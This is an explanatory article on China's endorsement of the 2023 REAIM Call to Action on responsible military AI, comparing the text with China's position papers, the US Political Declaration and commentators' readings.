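# China's endorsement of the 2023 REAIM Call to Action on responsible military AI

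## How did China come to endorse the Call to Action?

The REAIM Call to Action is a non-binding, 25-paragraph statement on the responsible use of artificial intelligence by armed forces. It came out of the first international summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea convened in The Hague on 15 and 16 February 2023. China, the United States and 55 other countries and territories endorsed the statement. China did not endorse the documents from the next two summits, the Blueprint for Action (Seoul, 2024) and the Pathways to Action (A Coruña, Spain, 2026). The United States endorsed the Blueprint but not the Pathways.

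The 2023 endorsement is the exception in China's record, and its significance depends partly on how it came about. The Dutch government left extensive records of the summit, but there is very little on China's decision.

### Military AI before the summit

For about a decade, diplomats' discussions of military AI were almost entirely about lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action, though states disagree on the exact definition. These talks began in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that bans or restricts particular types of weapons, and a group of governmental experts has led them since 2017. *Artificial Intelligence Beyond Weapons* (2023), published by the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, describes that group as the main place in the UN where military AI had come up.

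The narrow focus had two causes. First, autonomous weapons worried people most, according to Boulanin in *Governing the impact of artificial intelligence on international peace and security*, a chapter for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Second, the treaty is about weapons. Software that sorts intelligence, plans supply or advises a commander is not a weapon, even if it helps decide who gets attacked, so it falls outside the experts' mandate.

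The group also moved slowly, because the CCW works by consensus and a single state can block a formal decision. Its members agreed on 11 non-binding guiding principles in 2019, but the debate then stalled, according to Opinio Juris' *‘Responsible AI’ in the Military Domain* (2023). In May 2023, three months after the summit in The Hague, the chair proposed a description of autonomous weapons close to the most common working definition. The proposal failed after China objected that the language was not clear enough and Russia objected that the group had not discussed it enough.

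Outside the CCW, a different term was spreading: "responsible" AI. The US Department of Defense adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020, and NATO adopted its own in 2021. Both used the term, on the premise that armies will use AI anyway and that the practical question is how. The Netherlands, a NATO member, took this framing for its summit. China was therefore being asked to support a text built around an idea that the United States had brought into military policy.

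### From a treaty motion to a summit

The summit's origin was more ambitious than its result. On 24 April 2019 a Dutch member of parliament, Koopmans (2019), in *Motie van het lid Koopmans c.s*, called on the government to work with like-minded countries on new weapons that could kill on a vast scale and that existing non-proliferation treaties did not cover. The motion asked for a treaty or other binding international rules, as a later letter from the Government of the Netherlands to parliament spells out. (Some accounts date parliament's request to 2021. The documents show 2019.)

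Dutch ministers responded to the motion in September 2019 with a plan for an international conference in the coming year, but it was delayed. In a letter in October 2021, they set a new date of late 2022 and chose AI from the new technologies the motion might have covered, because it had so many military uses. The aim had also changed, and "relevant countries" and other interested parties were now meant to take a concrete step towards international agreements on military AI, based on existing international law.

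That was a smaller request to a wider group. Like-minded states would hardly have invited China to help draft a treaty, but it was difficult to leave China out of a meeting of countries relevant to AI. *Resultaten REAIM en afronding Motie Koopmans* (2023), an internal memo of April 2023 from the Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken, gives a reason that fits the change: binding agreements only make sense if enough countries support them.

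Wopke Hoekstra, then Dutch foreign minister, announced the summit at the UN General Assembly in September 2022. The stated aim was an agenda that would "ultimately lead to international agreements" (Government of the Netherlands, *The Netherlands to host international summit on artificial intelligence*, 2022). Over the next months, Dutch officials held regional consultations with states, talked to industry and ran an expert workshop, according to Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit*. Dutch embassies also held preparatory events. Branka Marijan, of the Canadian peace group Project Ploughshares, told Stocker (2023), in *Q&A*, that an embassy lunch in Ottawa was one of many. These accounts do not make clear whether Chinese officials took part in any of the consultations.

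The organisers took care not to intrude on the CCW's work on autonomous weapons. The summit would cover the use of force and the steps leading up to it, including intelligence, data analysis and command systems. The Government of the Netherlands' *Call for Proposals* (2022), which invited outside groups to run sessions, said that concerns about autonomous weapons belonged in "the appropriate fora". Hoekstra told reporters the same shortly before the opening. A government could therefore attend without conceding anything about where, or whether, states should negotiate limits on autonomous weapons. That probably made attending easier for China, which has a veto in the CCW but would have none over a Dutch-Korean text, though no Chinese official is on record giving this as a reason.

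### Two days in The Hague

Expectations for the summit were low. That week, iTnews Asia's *Dutch host first summit on 'responsible' use of AI in the military* reported that 50 countries were attending but were unlikely to endorse "even a weak statement of principles", which the Netherlands and South Korea were still drafting. Leading military powers had resisted limits on AI for fear of falling behind their rivals. Asked for comment, a Chinese embassy spokesperson pointed to an existing Chinese position paper.

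Most of what happened on 15 and 16 February was public. Universities, companies, think tanks and campaign groups ran about 25 panels, alongside a wargame, an academic forum and a product exhibition. There were some 2,000 delegates according to the Government of the Netherlands, and 2,500 according to the summit's own later account. Speakers most often discussed how people and machines should share decisions.

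On the second day, representatives of 80 states, many of them ministers, met for a closed round table, which produced the endorsements. China was included because the plan was to gather the countries that mattered for the technology, and Just Security names it among the participants that develop or are likely to use military AI. Russia would have qualified on the same grounds, but the organisers left it out because of its invasion of Ukraine. Sterling (2023) reported for Reuters, in *U.S., China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military AI*, that Ukraine did not attend either. China's representative, Jian Tan, said at the event that countries should work through the United Nations.

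At the close, Hoekstra presented the Call to Action, and South Korea offered to host a second summit. The United States launched its own Political Declaration, with a separate list of supporters. The Dutch also announced a Global Commission to study how to govern military AI. The 25 paragraphs of the Call to Action that REAIM (2023) published do not mention the commission, so a government that endorsed the text was not endorsing the commission. Boulanin is therefore mistaken in calling the commission the key element of the Call to Action.

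### Who drafted it, and did China ask for changes?

No public record shows how the text was negotiated or whether China sought changes to it. The April 2023 memo does not mention China. The remaining evidence comes from people who followed the summit, and they disagree about who drafted the text.

Teeratanabodee (2023), in *Inaugural Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain*, writes that more than 50 states, including China, "drafted and endorsed" the text, while companies and civil society had no part in the drafting. But Boulanin, who was at the summit, heard some government representatives complain that a limited group of mainly Western states had written the text and circulated it too late for others to study it properly. His account is more detailed, and it fits the report from that week that the two hosts were doing the drafting. Teeratanabodee's phrase may be shorthand for the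 list of endorsers. If Boulanin is right, China probably received a nearly finished document with little time to amend it, unless it belonged to the drafting group, which nobody has said it did.

Boulanin adds a detail that matters more for China than the authorship does. The organisers listed states as endorsers unless they actively opted out.

Under an opt-out rule, China could be listed without anyone in its foreign ministry approving the text or notifying the Dutch, so its name on the list doesn't prove that it actively endorsed the text. The listing wasn't necessarily an accident, though. Governments could apparently decline, since India, Brazil and South Africa all stayed off the list. China had a representative at the summit, and Reuters reported its support within a day, so it had time to object. No account of the summit mentions an objection. Still, Boulanin is the only source for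 the rule, and he doesn't say how individual governments responded to it. The public record supports only the claim that China knew of the text and let its name stand, though China may have done much more.

### The list of endorsers

The Dutch government's published list of endorsers has 57 entries. It includes four of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council (China, the United States, Britain and France), as well as Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey. It also includes Palestine, so "countries and territories" is a safer description than "states".

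Press reports gave a higher number. Reuters and Bloomberg's *Nations Debate AI on the Battlefield. Here Are Some Takeaways* both reported "more than 60" countries, and Courthouse News reported 60. The figure very likely came from *Speech by Minister Wopke Hoekstra at the REAIM Summit closing event* (Hoekstra, 2023), which includes the line "More than 60 countries have already endorsed the Call to Action". Two months later, a memo from his ministry put the number at "more than 50".

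Nobody seems to have explained the difference. The opt-out rule might explain it, though this is a guess. If the organisers began with every country in the room and removed those that declined, a count taken on the last afternoon would have been too high, and would have fallen as governments finished reading a text they had received late. The published list is more reliable anyway, and Boulanin also gives 57, out of 80 participating countries.

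Russia is not on the list of endorsers, although at least one widely read online account of the summit includes it. Russia was not invited to the summit and did not endorse the text afterwards.

Notable states that attended but did not endorse the Call to Action include India, Brazil, South Africa and Israel. Austria did not endorse it either. Courthouse News could not establish that day why some twenty participants had not endorsed it, and their reasons probably differed. Austria, Brazil and South Africa wanted a ban on autonomous weapons, and Just Security suggests that such states may have seen talk of responsible AI as a threat to that goal. India and Israel, by contrast, opposed the new rules on autonomous weapons that many states favoured in the CCW.

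China endorsed the Call to Action, while India, Brazil and South Africa, fellow members of the BRICS group of large non-Western economies, declined. A general reluctance among non-Western powers to join a Western-led text therefore can't have settled the matter for Beijing in 2023, though it may have played a part later.

### What endorsing means

The Call to Action is not a treaty, although news reports said that countries "signed" it. A treaty binds a state because the state consents to be bound, normally by signing and then ratifying it. The Call to Action has no provision for signature or ratification, and no date of entry into force. Its opening lines are addressed to companies, research institutions and international organisations as well as governments, and its last paragraph invites "all stakeholders worldwide" to join. A software firm can therefore support the Call to Action, although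 it could not become party to an arms control treaty.

The text also doesn't set up a body to check what endorsers do, or require them to report. Jessica Dorsey, a professor of international law at Utrecht University, complained to Reuters, "Where is the enforcement mechanism?" A government that endorsed the text and then ignored it or changed its mind would break no law, unless its conduct also broke a rule that already bound it. There is no withdrawal procedure because endorsement creates no legal commitment to withdraw from.

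An endorsement still matters in diplomacy because other governments can quote it to the state that gave it. It also puts that state on record as accepting that the subject belongs on the international agenda. Just Security identifies this as the main political significance of the Call to Action, together with the encouragement it gives to national policies. A state that goes back on its endorsement harms its reputation, though only slightly when the text is general.

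The Dutch meant to build on the Call to Action. The foreign ministry's memo describes the text as a possible first step towards international agreements on military AI, and sets the goal of a further concrete step at the next summit, in South Korea. China's support for the Call to Action gave the hosts a reason to hope for its support at that summit, but did not commit China to giving it.

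## What did the text ask of China, and how did it fit China's existing position?

By endorsing the Call to Action, China gave other governments little they could cite against it. In the four-page text REAIM published, endorsers make only three promises about their own conduct, all of them loose. China's own papers already covered most of the same topics, and they went further on human control over weapons. The points China wanted that the text left out were mostly about how powerful states should behave and where governments should make the rules.

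### Recognising, inviting and promising

The preamble lists worries about military AI, including unreliable systems, unclear liability and unintended escalation. Endorsers then stress that armed forces should use AI responsibly, "in full accordance with international legal obligations" and without undermining international security, stability and accountability. This is the closest the document comes to defining "responsible".

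Paragraphs 1 to 16 mostly record what endorsers accept as true or necessary. Seven of them begin "We recognise". Endorsers recognise, for example, that AI could reduce harm to civilians (paragraph 2) and that nobody can fully foresee its effects (paragraph 3). A few paragraphs describe good practice. Data for AI systems should meet legal and quality standards from early design onwards (paragraph 10), and military personnel who use AI should understand its limits, including biases in the data (paragraph 13). Neither paragraph makes anyone responsible for ensuring this.

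In paragraphs 17 to 25, under the heading "Our call to action", endorsers mostly invite, welcome or encourage. Only paragraph 18, on research, training and sharing knowledge, and paragraph 19, on national frameworks, single out states. Most of the other seven are addressed to universities, think tanks, companies or everyone at once.

The three promises are scattered through the text:

- In paragraph 6, endorsers promise to "work to ensure that humans remain responsible and accountable" for military decisions that involve AI.
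- In paragraph 11, they "strive to continue to engage with multiple stakeholders", meaning the various organisations that develop, deploy and use military AI.
- In paragraph 17, they are "committed to continuing the global dialogue" on responsible military AI in an inclusive way.

Two of these are promises to continue discussions. Only paragraph 6 touches on how a military uses AI. Paragraphs 14 and 21 come close to promises, since endorsers "promote" exchanges of good practice and "support" research, but the endorsers do not specify what they will do or fund.

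### Speed, oversight and national rules

Paragraph 8 describes two opposite risks. An army that adopts AI too late may end up at a military disadvantage, while one that adopts it too early, "without sufficient research, testing and assurance", may cause unintended harm. Avoiding one risk makes the other worse, because testing takes time and a rival may not wait. Zhu and Su's 2023 Tsinghua University report on the summit, *人工智能全球安全治理的发展态势与新动向*, describes the Dutch general Onno Eichelsheim arguing that if rivals speed up their military AI, the Netherlands will have to do the same to stay secure. Endorsers do not rank the two risks or say how much testing is enough. They only see a need to exchange more lessons about reducing risk, so governments can cite paragraph 8 whether they want to adopt military AI quickly or cautiously.

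In paragraph 12, endorsers reiterate the importance of "appropriate safeguards and human oversight", but they do not say whether the person overseeing a system must approve each action or must be able to stop it. They add that they are "bearing in mind human limitations due to constraints in time and capacities", and they did not have to choose between two possible readings of this phrase. It could be a warning that an operator with ten seconds to check a target is not really overseeing the system, so armies should design their systems to account for this. Or it could excuse lighter oversight wherever machines act too fast for people to follow, as in missile defence.

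Paragraph 19 invites states to develop "national frameworks, strategies and principles on responsible AI". It doesn't specify what these should contain, when they are due or whether a state should publish them. Paragraph 15 recognises that implementation "differs per state", which leaves each government to decide for itself what responsible use requires.

### What the text leaves out

The Call to Action does not contain the words "nuclear", "weapon" or "autonomous". It uses the terms "human oversight" and "human involvement", but not "human control". It does not mention the United Nations, and the closest phrase is "the multilateral level" in paragraph 16. It refers to international law but not to international humanitarian law, the branch that protects civilians and limits how armies may fight. It has no definitions, deadlines, reporting duties or means of verification.

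Some of these gaps follow from the design of the summit, whose organisers had left autonomous weapons to the CCW. Zhu and Su see a broader shift from regulating military equipment to regulating military conduct. They quote Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's high representative for disarmament, who told the summit that recent arms control discussions focus more on which behaviour is responsible. They suggest several possible reasons for the shift: nobody has defined the technologies clearly enough to limit them, technologically strong states may want to secure their lead before agreeing to limits, and a state that develops the language of "responsible AI" early gains an advantage in setting the rules. The text did not require China to give up any weapon or disclose any programme.

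The Call to Action also does not use the phrase "arms race." According to Zhu and Su, Australia's foreign minister, Penny Wong, spoke at the summit about the growing pressure for an arms race in the Indo-Pacific. Preventing one was already a stated Chinese aim.

### What would count as a breach?

Suppose a Chinese AI system mistakes a fishing boat for a warship, and a missile crew fires on the boat. To cite paragraph 6 against China, an observer would have to show that no human was responsible. But China could name either the commander who gave the order or the crew that fired as responsible.

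Even if the system picked the target and fired by itself, China could still name the officer who switched it on. Paragraph 6 is about who is responsible for a decision, and an officer can be held responsible for a weapon that nobody was able to stop. The observer would have a stronger case if a Chinese inquiry concluded that nobody was to blame. Even then, endorsers promised only to "work to ensure" human responsibility, so China could reply that it was still drafting its rules. The clearest breach would be a military regulation that excused officers from blame for whatever an AI system did. Few governments would write such a regulation, fewer would publish it, and the Call to Action gives outsiders no way to ask whether one exists.

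Paragraph 19 is even harder to violate. During the summit, a US defence official made a complaint roughly relevant to it, telling the news site Defense One that neither China nor Russia had publicly stated its procedures for making sure that military AI works safely and reliably. Another American official, Diane Staheli, said that the Pentagon had adopted six guiding documents on responsible AI. Zhu and Su, who report both remarks, reply that the United States has more technology, management experience and practical use to draw on, so it produces rules sooner than other countries, including its allies. They do not name a Chinese procedure that the first official had overlooked.

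Even if the official was right, China did not violate the Call to Action, because a state is free to ignore an invitation. China could also have internal rules that it keeps secret, or could present its position papers as its "principles". Teeratanabodee proposed urging supporting states to draw up a roadmap and using the second summit to follow up on their progress, which would at least have let observers say that China was late.

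### What China had already said

China's main statement on military AI was fourteen months old when the summit opened. Xinhua (2021), the state news agency, reported that China submitted a position paper to a CCW review conference on 13 December 2021, and that Li Song, its disarmament ambassador, called it China's first proposal for regulating military AI. The *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2021) has eight headings, from strategic security to international cooperation. Nearly all of it is about what "countries" in general should do. It does not describe what the Chinese armed forces do, so it is limited evidence of Chinese practice.

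In November 2022, China submitted a paper on AI ethics to another CCW meeting, as Wang (2022) reported in *Paper calls for ethical governance of artificial intelligence*. Most of the paper is about AI in general. China (2022) called on governments to make developers keep AI "always under the control of humans" and to set up ethical rules that suit their own national conditions. Three years later, in a CCW working paper, China (2025) still cited both documents as its proposals for regulating military AI.

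Tan Jian, China's ambassador to the Netherlands and head of its delegation, spoke on 16 February 2023, the day of the endorsements. Shine's *China attaches great importance to AI security governance* gives the fullest report of the speech. Tan cited the two papers, urged respect for international law and ethics, and asked for developing countries to have more of a voice. Tan also called the United Nations the "main channel" for governing AI, opposed the pursuit of "absolute military advantage and hegemony" through AI, and objected to "man-made barriers" in science and technology.

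The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN covered the speech and the Call to Action together. Its article *China urges unity of all nations for 'responsible' use of military AI* (2023) repeated the Reuters report that China and the United States were among the supporters. Because Chinese state media were telling foreign audiences about the endorsement at the time, it is less likely that China's name was on the list unnoticed, though this doesn't show who in Beijing approved it. Neither Shine nor CGTN reports any comment by Tan on the text itself.

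### Where the positions match

Much of the Call to Action has a close counterpart in China's two papers.

| Subject | Call to Action (paragraph) | China's papers (year) |
|---|---|---|
| Who answers for decisions | Humans "remain responsible and accountable" (6) | Humans are the "final subject of responsibility" (2021) |
| Adopting AI too early | Premature adoption may cause "inadvertent harm" (8) | States should avoid "premature use" of technologies with serious consequences (2021, 2022) |
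| Users' knowledge | Personnel should understand AI systems and their limits (13) | Personnel should understand functions, limits and risks (2022) |
| Developing countries | They should benefit from responsible military AI (15) | Developed countries should help them strengthen governance (2021) |
| National rules | States develop their own frameworks (19) | States build ethical systems "suited to their national conditions" (2022) |

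These matches show that China could endorse most of the text without changing its stated policy. They don't show that China shaped it, since many governments wrote about AI in similar terms by 2023 and no record of the drafting has come to light. China has kept its emphasis on national choice. In a 2025 submission to the UN, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security by the Application*, it again asked all countries to set up domestic rules "based on their national conditions".

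Paragraph 8 is a partial exception, because China's papers warn about adopting AI too early but not too late. In its 2021 paper, China does accept that countries will develop advanced weapons and strengthen their "legitimate defense capabilities", so the idea of falling behind was not new to Beijing.

China's stated standard on human control is stricter than the one it endorsed. According to the 2021 paper, weapon systems "must be under human control", and countries must make efforts to ensure that people can suspend them at any time. If China fielded a weapon that nobody could suspend, critics could cite China's own paper but would find little in paragraph 6 of the Call to Action to support their objection.

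The standard is weaker in China's proposal for a ban. In a July working paper on autonomous weapons, China (2022) proposed considering a legal ban on "unacceptable" systems, defined as those with all five of these traits: they are lethal, run without human control for their whole task, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn on their own in ways that exceed human expectations. "Acceptable" weapons are always under human control and can be suspended at any time, and China wanted each country to decide on its own measures for them. Some weapons fit neither category. A lethal drone that nobody can recall but that attacks only tanks is not acceptable, because nobody can suspend it, but it is not clearly unacceptable, because it doesn't kill indiscriminately. Still, the working paper offers categories that people can debate, which the Call to Action does not.

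### What China asked for and did not get

China objects to technology barriers in both papers and in Tan's speech. The 2021 paper opposes "overstretching the notion of national security", and the ethics paper objects to "exclusive groups" and the "malicious obstruction" of other countries' technological development. Neither paper names a country, but the obvious candidate is the United States, which sharply tightened its controls on selling advanced chips to China in October 2022, a month before the ethics paper. Zhu and Su explicitly accuse the United States and Europe of building "small circles" that shut China out of AI governance. The Call to Action does not address this complaint. If anything, it leans towards the opposite view, since paragraph 23 asks companies to share good practices while "bearing in mind national security considerations".

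The text also does not mention "absolute military advantage", which the 2021 paper asks countries, "especially major countries", to stop seeking. China did not define the phrase, but it probably had the United States in mind here as well. A state trying to catch up gives up little by asking the leading state not to get too far ahead. Endorsing paragraph 8 did not contradict this demand, because a state can try to avoid a disadvantage without seeking total superiority.

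The role of the United Nations is less clear. The 2021 paper does not mention the UN, although China submitted it under a UN treaty and used it to ask for a "universal international regime". Tan's description of the UN as the "main channel" was therefore more specific than the paper. China could endorse the Call to Action without giving up this preference, since paragraph 17 commits endorsers to a global dialogue but does not name the UN, future REAIM summits or any other venue. A state could therefore decline every later REAIM document and still meet the commitment by taking part in dialogue elsewhere.

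In its 2025 submission to the UN, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs supported the UN's "due role" and also welcomed "inclusive platforms" for discussion, which leaves room for other forums. In June 2026, China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, said at UN talks on military AI that weapon systems should remain under human control at all times, according to Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026). China had made the same demand in 2021, but the Call to Action did not include it.

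## How did commentators read an endorsement shared with the United States?

Commentators debated whether it was useful for both China and the United States to endorse such a general text, and whether China would go on to support anything stricter. Few took the joint endorsement to mean that the two countries agreed on how militaries should use AI.

### A shared agenda

The most favorable early reading came from Just Security on 13 March 2023. Its analysts conceded that the Call to Action was "relatively unspecific" but valued its broad support. "Responsible AI" had mostly been an American and NATO phrase until then. Now 57 governments had endorsed the Call, and their support might eventually lead to industry standards, national regulations or international agreements.

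Commentators were less sure about China. Western governments and institutions had driven most of the summit, so much depended on what other states did next. China might help work out what responsible AI meant in practice, or it might "seek alternative approaches to regulating military AI". Just Security similarly questioned whether the United States would be willing to work with China on the contentious parts of the US Political Declaration.

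Carnegie Council's *From Principles to Action* (2024) describes REAIM as one of the few venues where Chinese and American officials met to discuss military AI. That gave it a practical use, even if China arguably conceded little by agreeing to an agenda, having already brought its own paper on the subject to the CCW in 2021. The doubt about China's further engagement still looks justified. Shortly before the 2026 summit, when the United States had stepped back, Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)* judged it "rather unlikely" that China would take on a larger role.

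### Too weak to restrain anyone

Other critics thought the summit had produced too little, regardless of who endorsed the results. They were criticizing two documents, the Call to Action and the US Political Declaration, and press reports often did not distinguish complaints about one from complaints about the other.

Jessica Dorsey, the Utrecht law professor, criticised both the Call to Action and the US proposal. She told Courthouse News that the Call to Action added language that "further obscures a way toward a legally binding instrument". She also told Reuters that states could develop military AI as they saw fit "as long as they can say it is 'responsible'". According to Sterling, she called the US proposal a "missed opportunity" for leadership.

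Human Rights Watch's first response, in the same Reuters report, addressed only the US proposal. It challenged Washington to define "appropriate" in the proposal's call for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over weapons that use AI. A month later, two of its staff, Bonnie Docherty and Mary Wareham, criticised both the US proposal and the Call to Action in Just Security's *Regional Solidarity Crucial in Future Treaty Negotiations*. They argued that both documents let states keep developing autonomous weapons as long as they follow existing law and ethical principles, and so might even encourage investment in them. They preferred the Belén Communiqué, issued a week after the summit in The Hague, in which more than 30 Latin American and Caribbean states called for urgent negotiations on a treaty.

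The campaign group Stop Killer Robots was harshest about the American text. Its *USA announces feeble Political Declaration* (2023) ranks that text among the weakest proposals any state had made in the UN talks. The group also saw it as a retreat, because the United States and five allies had already accepted in writing that some autonomous weapons must be prohibited. It criticized the Call to Action more briefly, calling both texts "vague and incoherent" and complaining that their release at the closing ceremony had left participants no chance to discuss them.

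None of these critics singled out China's endorsement. Docherty and Wareham listed both China and the United States among the countries investing heavily in autonomous weapons, so they had little reason to be impressed that the two had endorsed a text that set no limits.

The best reply is that China and the United States would probably not have endorsed a stricter text. This explains why the hosts settled for a weak one, but it doesn't rebut Dorsey's point that the text restrains nobody. Lauren Sanders, a researcher at the University of Queensland, told Courthouse News that treaties are hard to update when technology moves quickly and also has civilian uses. Her example was a Japanese system for sorting pastries that, within a few years, was identifying cancer cells. Docherty and Wareham proposed that like-minded states negotiate without a consensus rule. They cited the 2017 treaty banning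 nuclear weapons as a precedent, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might change opinion, but it would not bind China unless China chose to join.

### A reading from Tsinghua

Zhu and Su, in a Tsinghua report published on 23 March 2023, were also critical, but mainly of the United States. They saw "responsible AI" as part of a longer American effort to write the rules for AI. In their account, the United States put its own values into the AI principles that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, published in 2019 and the G20 then adopted. They say it first resisted a French and Canadian plan for a Global Partnership on AI, then joined for fear of losing influence over the rules. At the REAIM summit, they argue, American officials presented the Pentagon as a model of responsible AI to gain prestige for the next round of rule-making.

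They also thought that remarks like the US defence official's complaint about Chinese and Russian secrecy made cooperation on AI security harder.

American sources support part of this history. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note in the American Journal of International Law, traces the military use of "responsible AI" to a Pentagon strategy of 2018. But the phrase has spread beyond the United States. The Netherlands and South Korea ran the summit, and Zhu and Su themselves report that the UN's disarmament chief accepted the framework. In its 2025 submission to the UN, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs also used the word, describing its own 2021 paper as a set of proposals on "responsible development and use of AI in military domain".

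Zhu and Su report in one sentence that more than 60 countries endorsed the Call to Action, but they don't mention that China was one of them. This is surprising, because the endorsement would have been an easy answer to the American official. Perhaps they thought it was unimportant, or awkward for their argument that the phrase served American influence. Their report comes from a university and is not evidence of what the Chinese government thought.

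### The US Political Declaration as a test

The Political Declaration covers the same subject as the Call to Action in more detail, so comparing the two is a way to test how far the agreement went. At its launch, the Declaration had twelve guidelines. Under them, states should, for example, review the legality of military AI, have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses such as weapons, and keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

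No state had publicly endorsed the February 2023 US political declaration on military AI by late October. American diplomats had been consulting other governments, and the version they released in November was softer in several places. Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* quotes some of the February wording. Steene and Jenks (2023) print the November text with a commentary in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*.

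| Subject | February 2023 | November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of measures | 12 | 10 |
| Nuclear weapons | "Human control and involvement" in decisions to use them | No mention |
| Human judgment | "Appropriate levels" of it over AI weapons | "Appropriate care" by personnel, who receive training to make "context-informed judgments" |
| Switching systems off | States should build in the ability to do so | One example of an "appropriate" safeguard |
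| Exports | A topic for further talks | No mention |

Bonnie Jenkins, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told reporters why the United States had removed the nuclear statement. She said that many governments had welcomed it but that the issue needed more discussion, and the United States did not want it to become "a stumbling block for States to endorse" (Breaking Defense, November 2023).

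The revised Declaration was still more demanding than the Call to Action. Endorsers say they "will" implement the ten measures and release "appropriate information" about how they do so. Shawn Steene, a Pentagon adviser who helped develop the text, and his co-author Chris Jenks cite the Pentagon's reviews of most autonomous weapons, before formal development and again before fielding, as an example of senior oversight. The measures leave room for secrecy, however. Under paragraph F, a state's own defence personnel should be able to audit its AI systems, but outsiders need not have that ability.

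Support grew quickly after the revision. On 1 November 2023 Vice President Kamala Harris announced that 31 countries had joined the United States, and by 13 November the number was 45. They included close allies such as Britain and Japan, but also Hungary, Libya and Turkey. In March 2024 delegates from 60 countries met near Washington. They chose five countries to lead the follow-up work, according to Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push* (2024). The total reached 58 by the end of that year, according to *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The process stopped when the US administration changed in 2025.

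China never joined the US-led declaration on responsible military use of AI. Amber Wang reported its absence in November 2023 in *US-led AI declaration on responsible military use sees 45 countries join*. No account of the countries that joined later includes China, whose endorsement would have been major news.

### Why endorse one text and not the other?

Tong Zhao, who studies Chinese arms control policy at the Carnegie Endowment, told Breaking Defense at the time that China's diplomacy focused on "rivaling and counterbalancing US efforts" to set standards for AI. He added that China frequently resists endorsing "responsible" practices because it sees responsibility as a politically charged idea with no objective meaning. The second point can't be the whole explanation, since China had endorsed the REAIM Call to Action on responsible military AI nine months earlier.

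Branka Marijan of Project Ploughshares, writing for C4ISRNET, argued that China would accept only non-binding texts "on its terms", and that its support for them did not show it was willing to accept binding law. As evidence she cited China's abstention that autumn on the first UN resolution on autonomous weapons, which passed a General Assembly committee by 164 votes to five. Catherine Connolly of Stop Killer Robots gave a different explanation for the abstention, which weakens that evidence. She attributed it to disagreement with parts of the resolution, including its definitions, and noted that China had previously supported a legal instrument, though on a very narrow definition of the weapons concerned. The Call to Action was also not obviously on China's terms, since it left out so many of China's demands.

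The analysts in Wang's article gave a simpler explanation, that China was more interested in multilateral discussions than in limiting its own military options. This fits the two documents well, since endorsers of the Call to Action mostly promise to keep talking, while endorsers of the Declaration agree to take specific measures and publish information about them. The promise to publish may have been especially unwelcome in Beijing, whose papers on military AI do not describe what its own armed forces do.

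In *What does global military AI governance need?*, Javadi and Onderco (2024) see the Declaration as a tool for building a coalition against China, and suggest that the Call to Action "apparently" left it unmentioned partly to keep China's endorsement. They give no evidence for that motive, and it is hard to reconcile with their own account, in which the Declaration's launch surprised the organisers. Unless someone had warned the drafters that the Declaration was coming, they could not have decided to leave it out.

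The test is therefore flawed, because the Declaration was both more specific than the Call to Action and American, and either could explain China's absence. Some of its content would have been easy for China to accept. For instance, China's own standard on suspending weapons was stricter than the November wording on switching systems off. Austria, unlike China, declined the Call to Action but joined the Declaration and helped lead the follow-up work, so endorsing the general text was not simply a first step toward endorsing the specific one.

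In 2023, China and the United States both judged that endorsing the Call to Action had little downside for them. Their shared endorsement is somewhat informative, because India and Israel did not endorse the text, but it doesn't show that Beijing and Washington understood it in the same way. Brookings and Tsinghua University have run an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security since 2019, and Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* records that the American and Chinese experts needed parallel glossaries to understand each other precisely. The Call to Action has no glossary, so each government could endorse "human oversight" as it understood the term.

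### How the endorsement looks in retrospect

Later writers have mostly treated the 2023 endorsement as part of a decline in Chinese and American support. In *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), published by RSIS, a Singapore research school, Manoj Harjani and Mei Ching Liu compare the two powers' support across all three summits and treat endorsement of the 2026 text as a "barometer" of how far states support limits on military AI. Endorsement is a weaker measure of that for 2023, because the Call to Action contained hardly any limits.

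Horowitz and Kahn, in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, make more modest claims about the REAIM documents, describing them as mostly common-sense commitments that show what worries governments at the time. Michael Horowitz was a Pentagon official in 2023 and defended the Pentagon's autonomous weapons policy at the first summit, so he is not a neutral observer. On their reading, China's endorsement was an ordinary act, and the later refusals need more explanation.

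American policy has also changed. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) reports that a Pentagon memo of January 2026 apparently dropped the requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase the organisation had found too vague three years earlier. It is therefore misleading to treat the American position as fixed when comparing China's with it.

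Chinese sources hardly mention the endorsement. The foreign ministry's 2025 submission to the UN lists the 2021 position paper and a 2023 Chinese initiative on AI governance as China's record on military AI, but omits the Call to Action. Xiao (2025), who had edited Zhu and Su's report at Tsinghua, also omits it when looking for common ground with Washington in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*. Xiao argues that mutual suspicion has narrowed the room for cooperation and recommends starting with less sensitive matters, such as safety principles and best practices. These are close to the contents of the Call to Action, but Xiao instead cites as a precedent the understanding between Xi Jinping and Joe Biden that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

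A 2026 Reuters report on the third REAIM summit, published in Dawn as *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, described the endorsers at both earlier summits as "excluding China", although China had endorsed the 2023 Call to Action.

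## Why did China not endorse the 2024 Blueprint for Action?

China has given no public reason for not endorsing the Blueprint for Action. The Blueprint was more detailed than the Call to Action and included a clause on nuclear weapons. China's later conduct suggests that the nuclear clause was probably one reason, but that China was also reluctant to accept specific limits of any kind.

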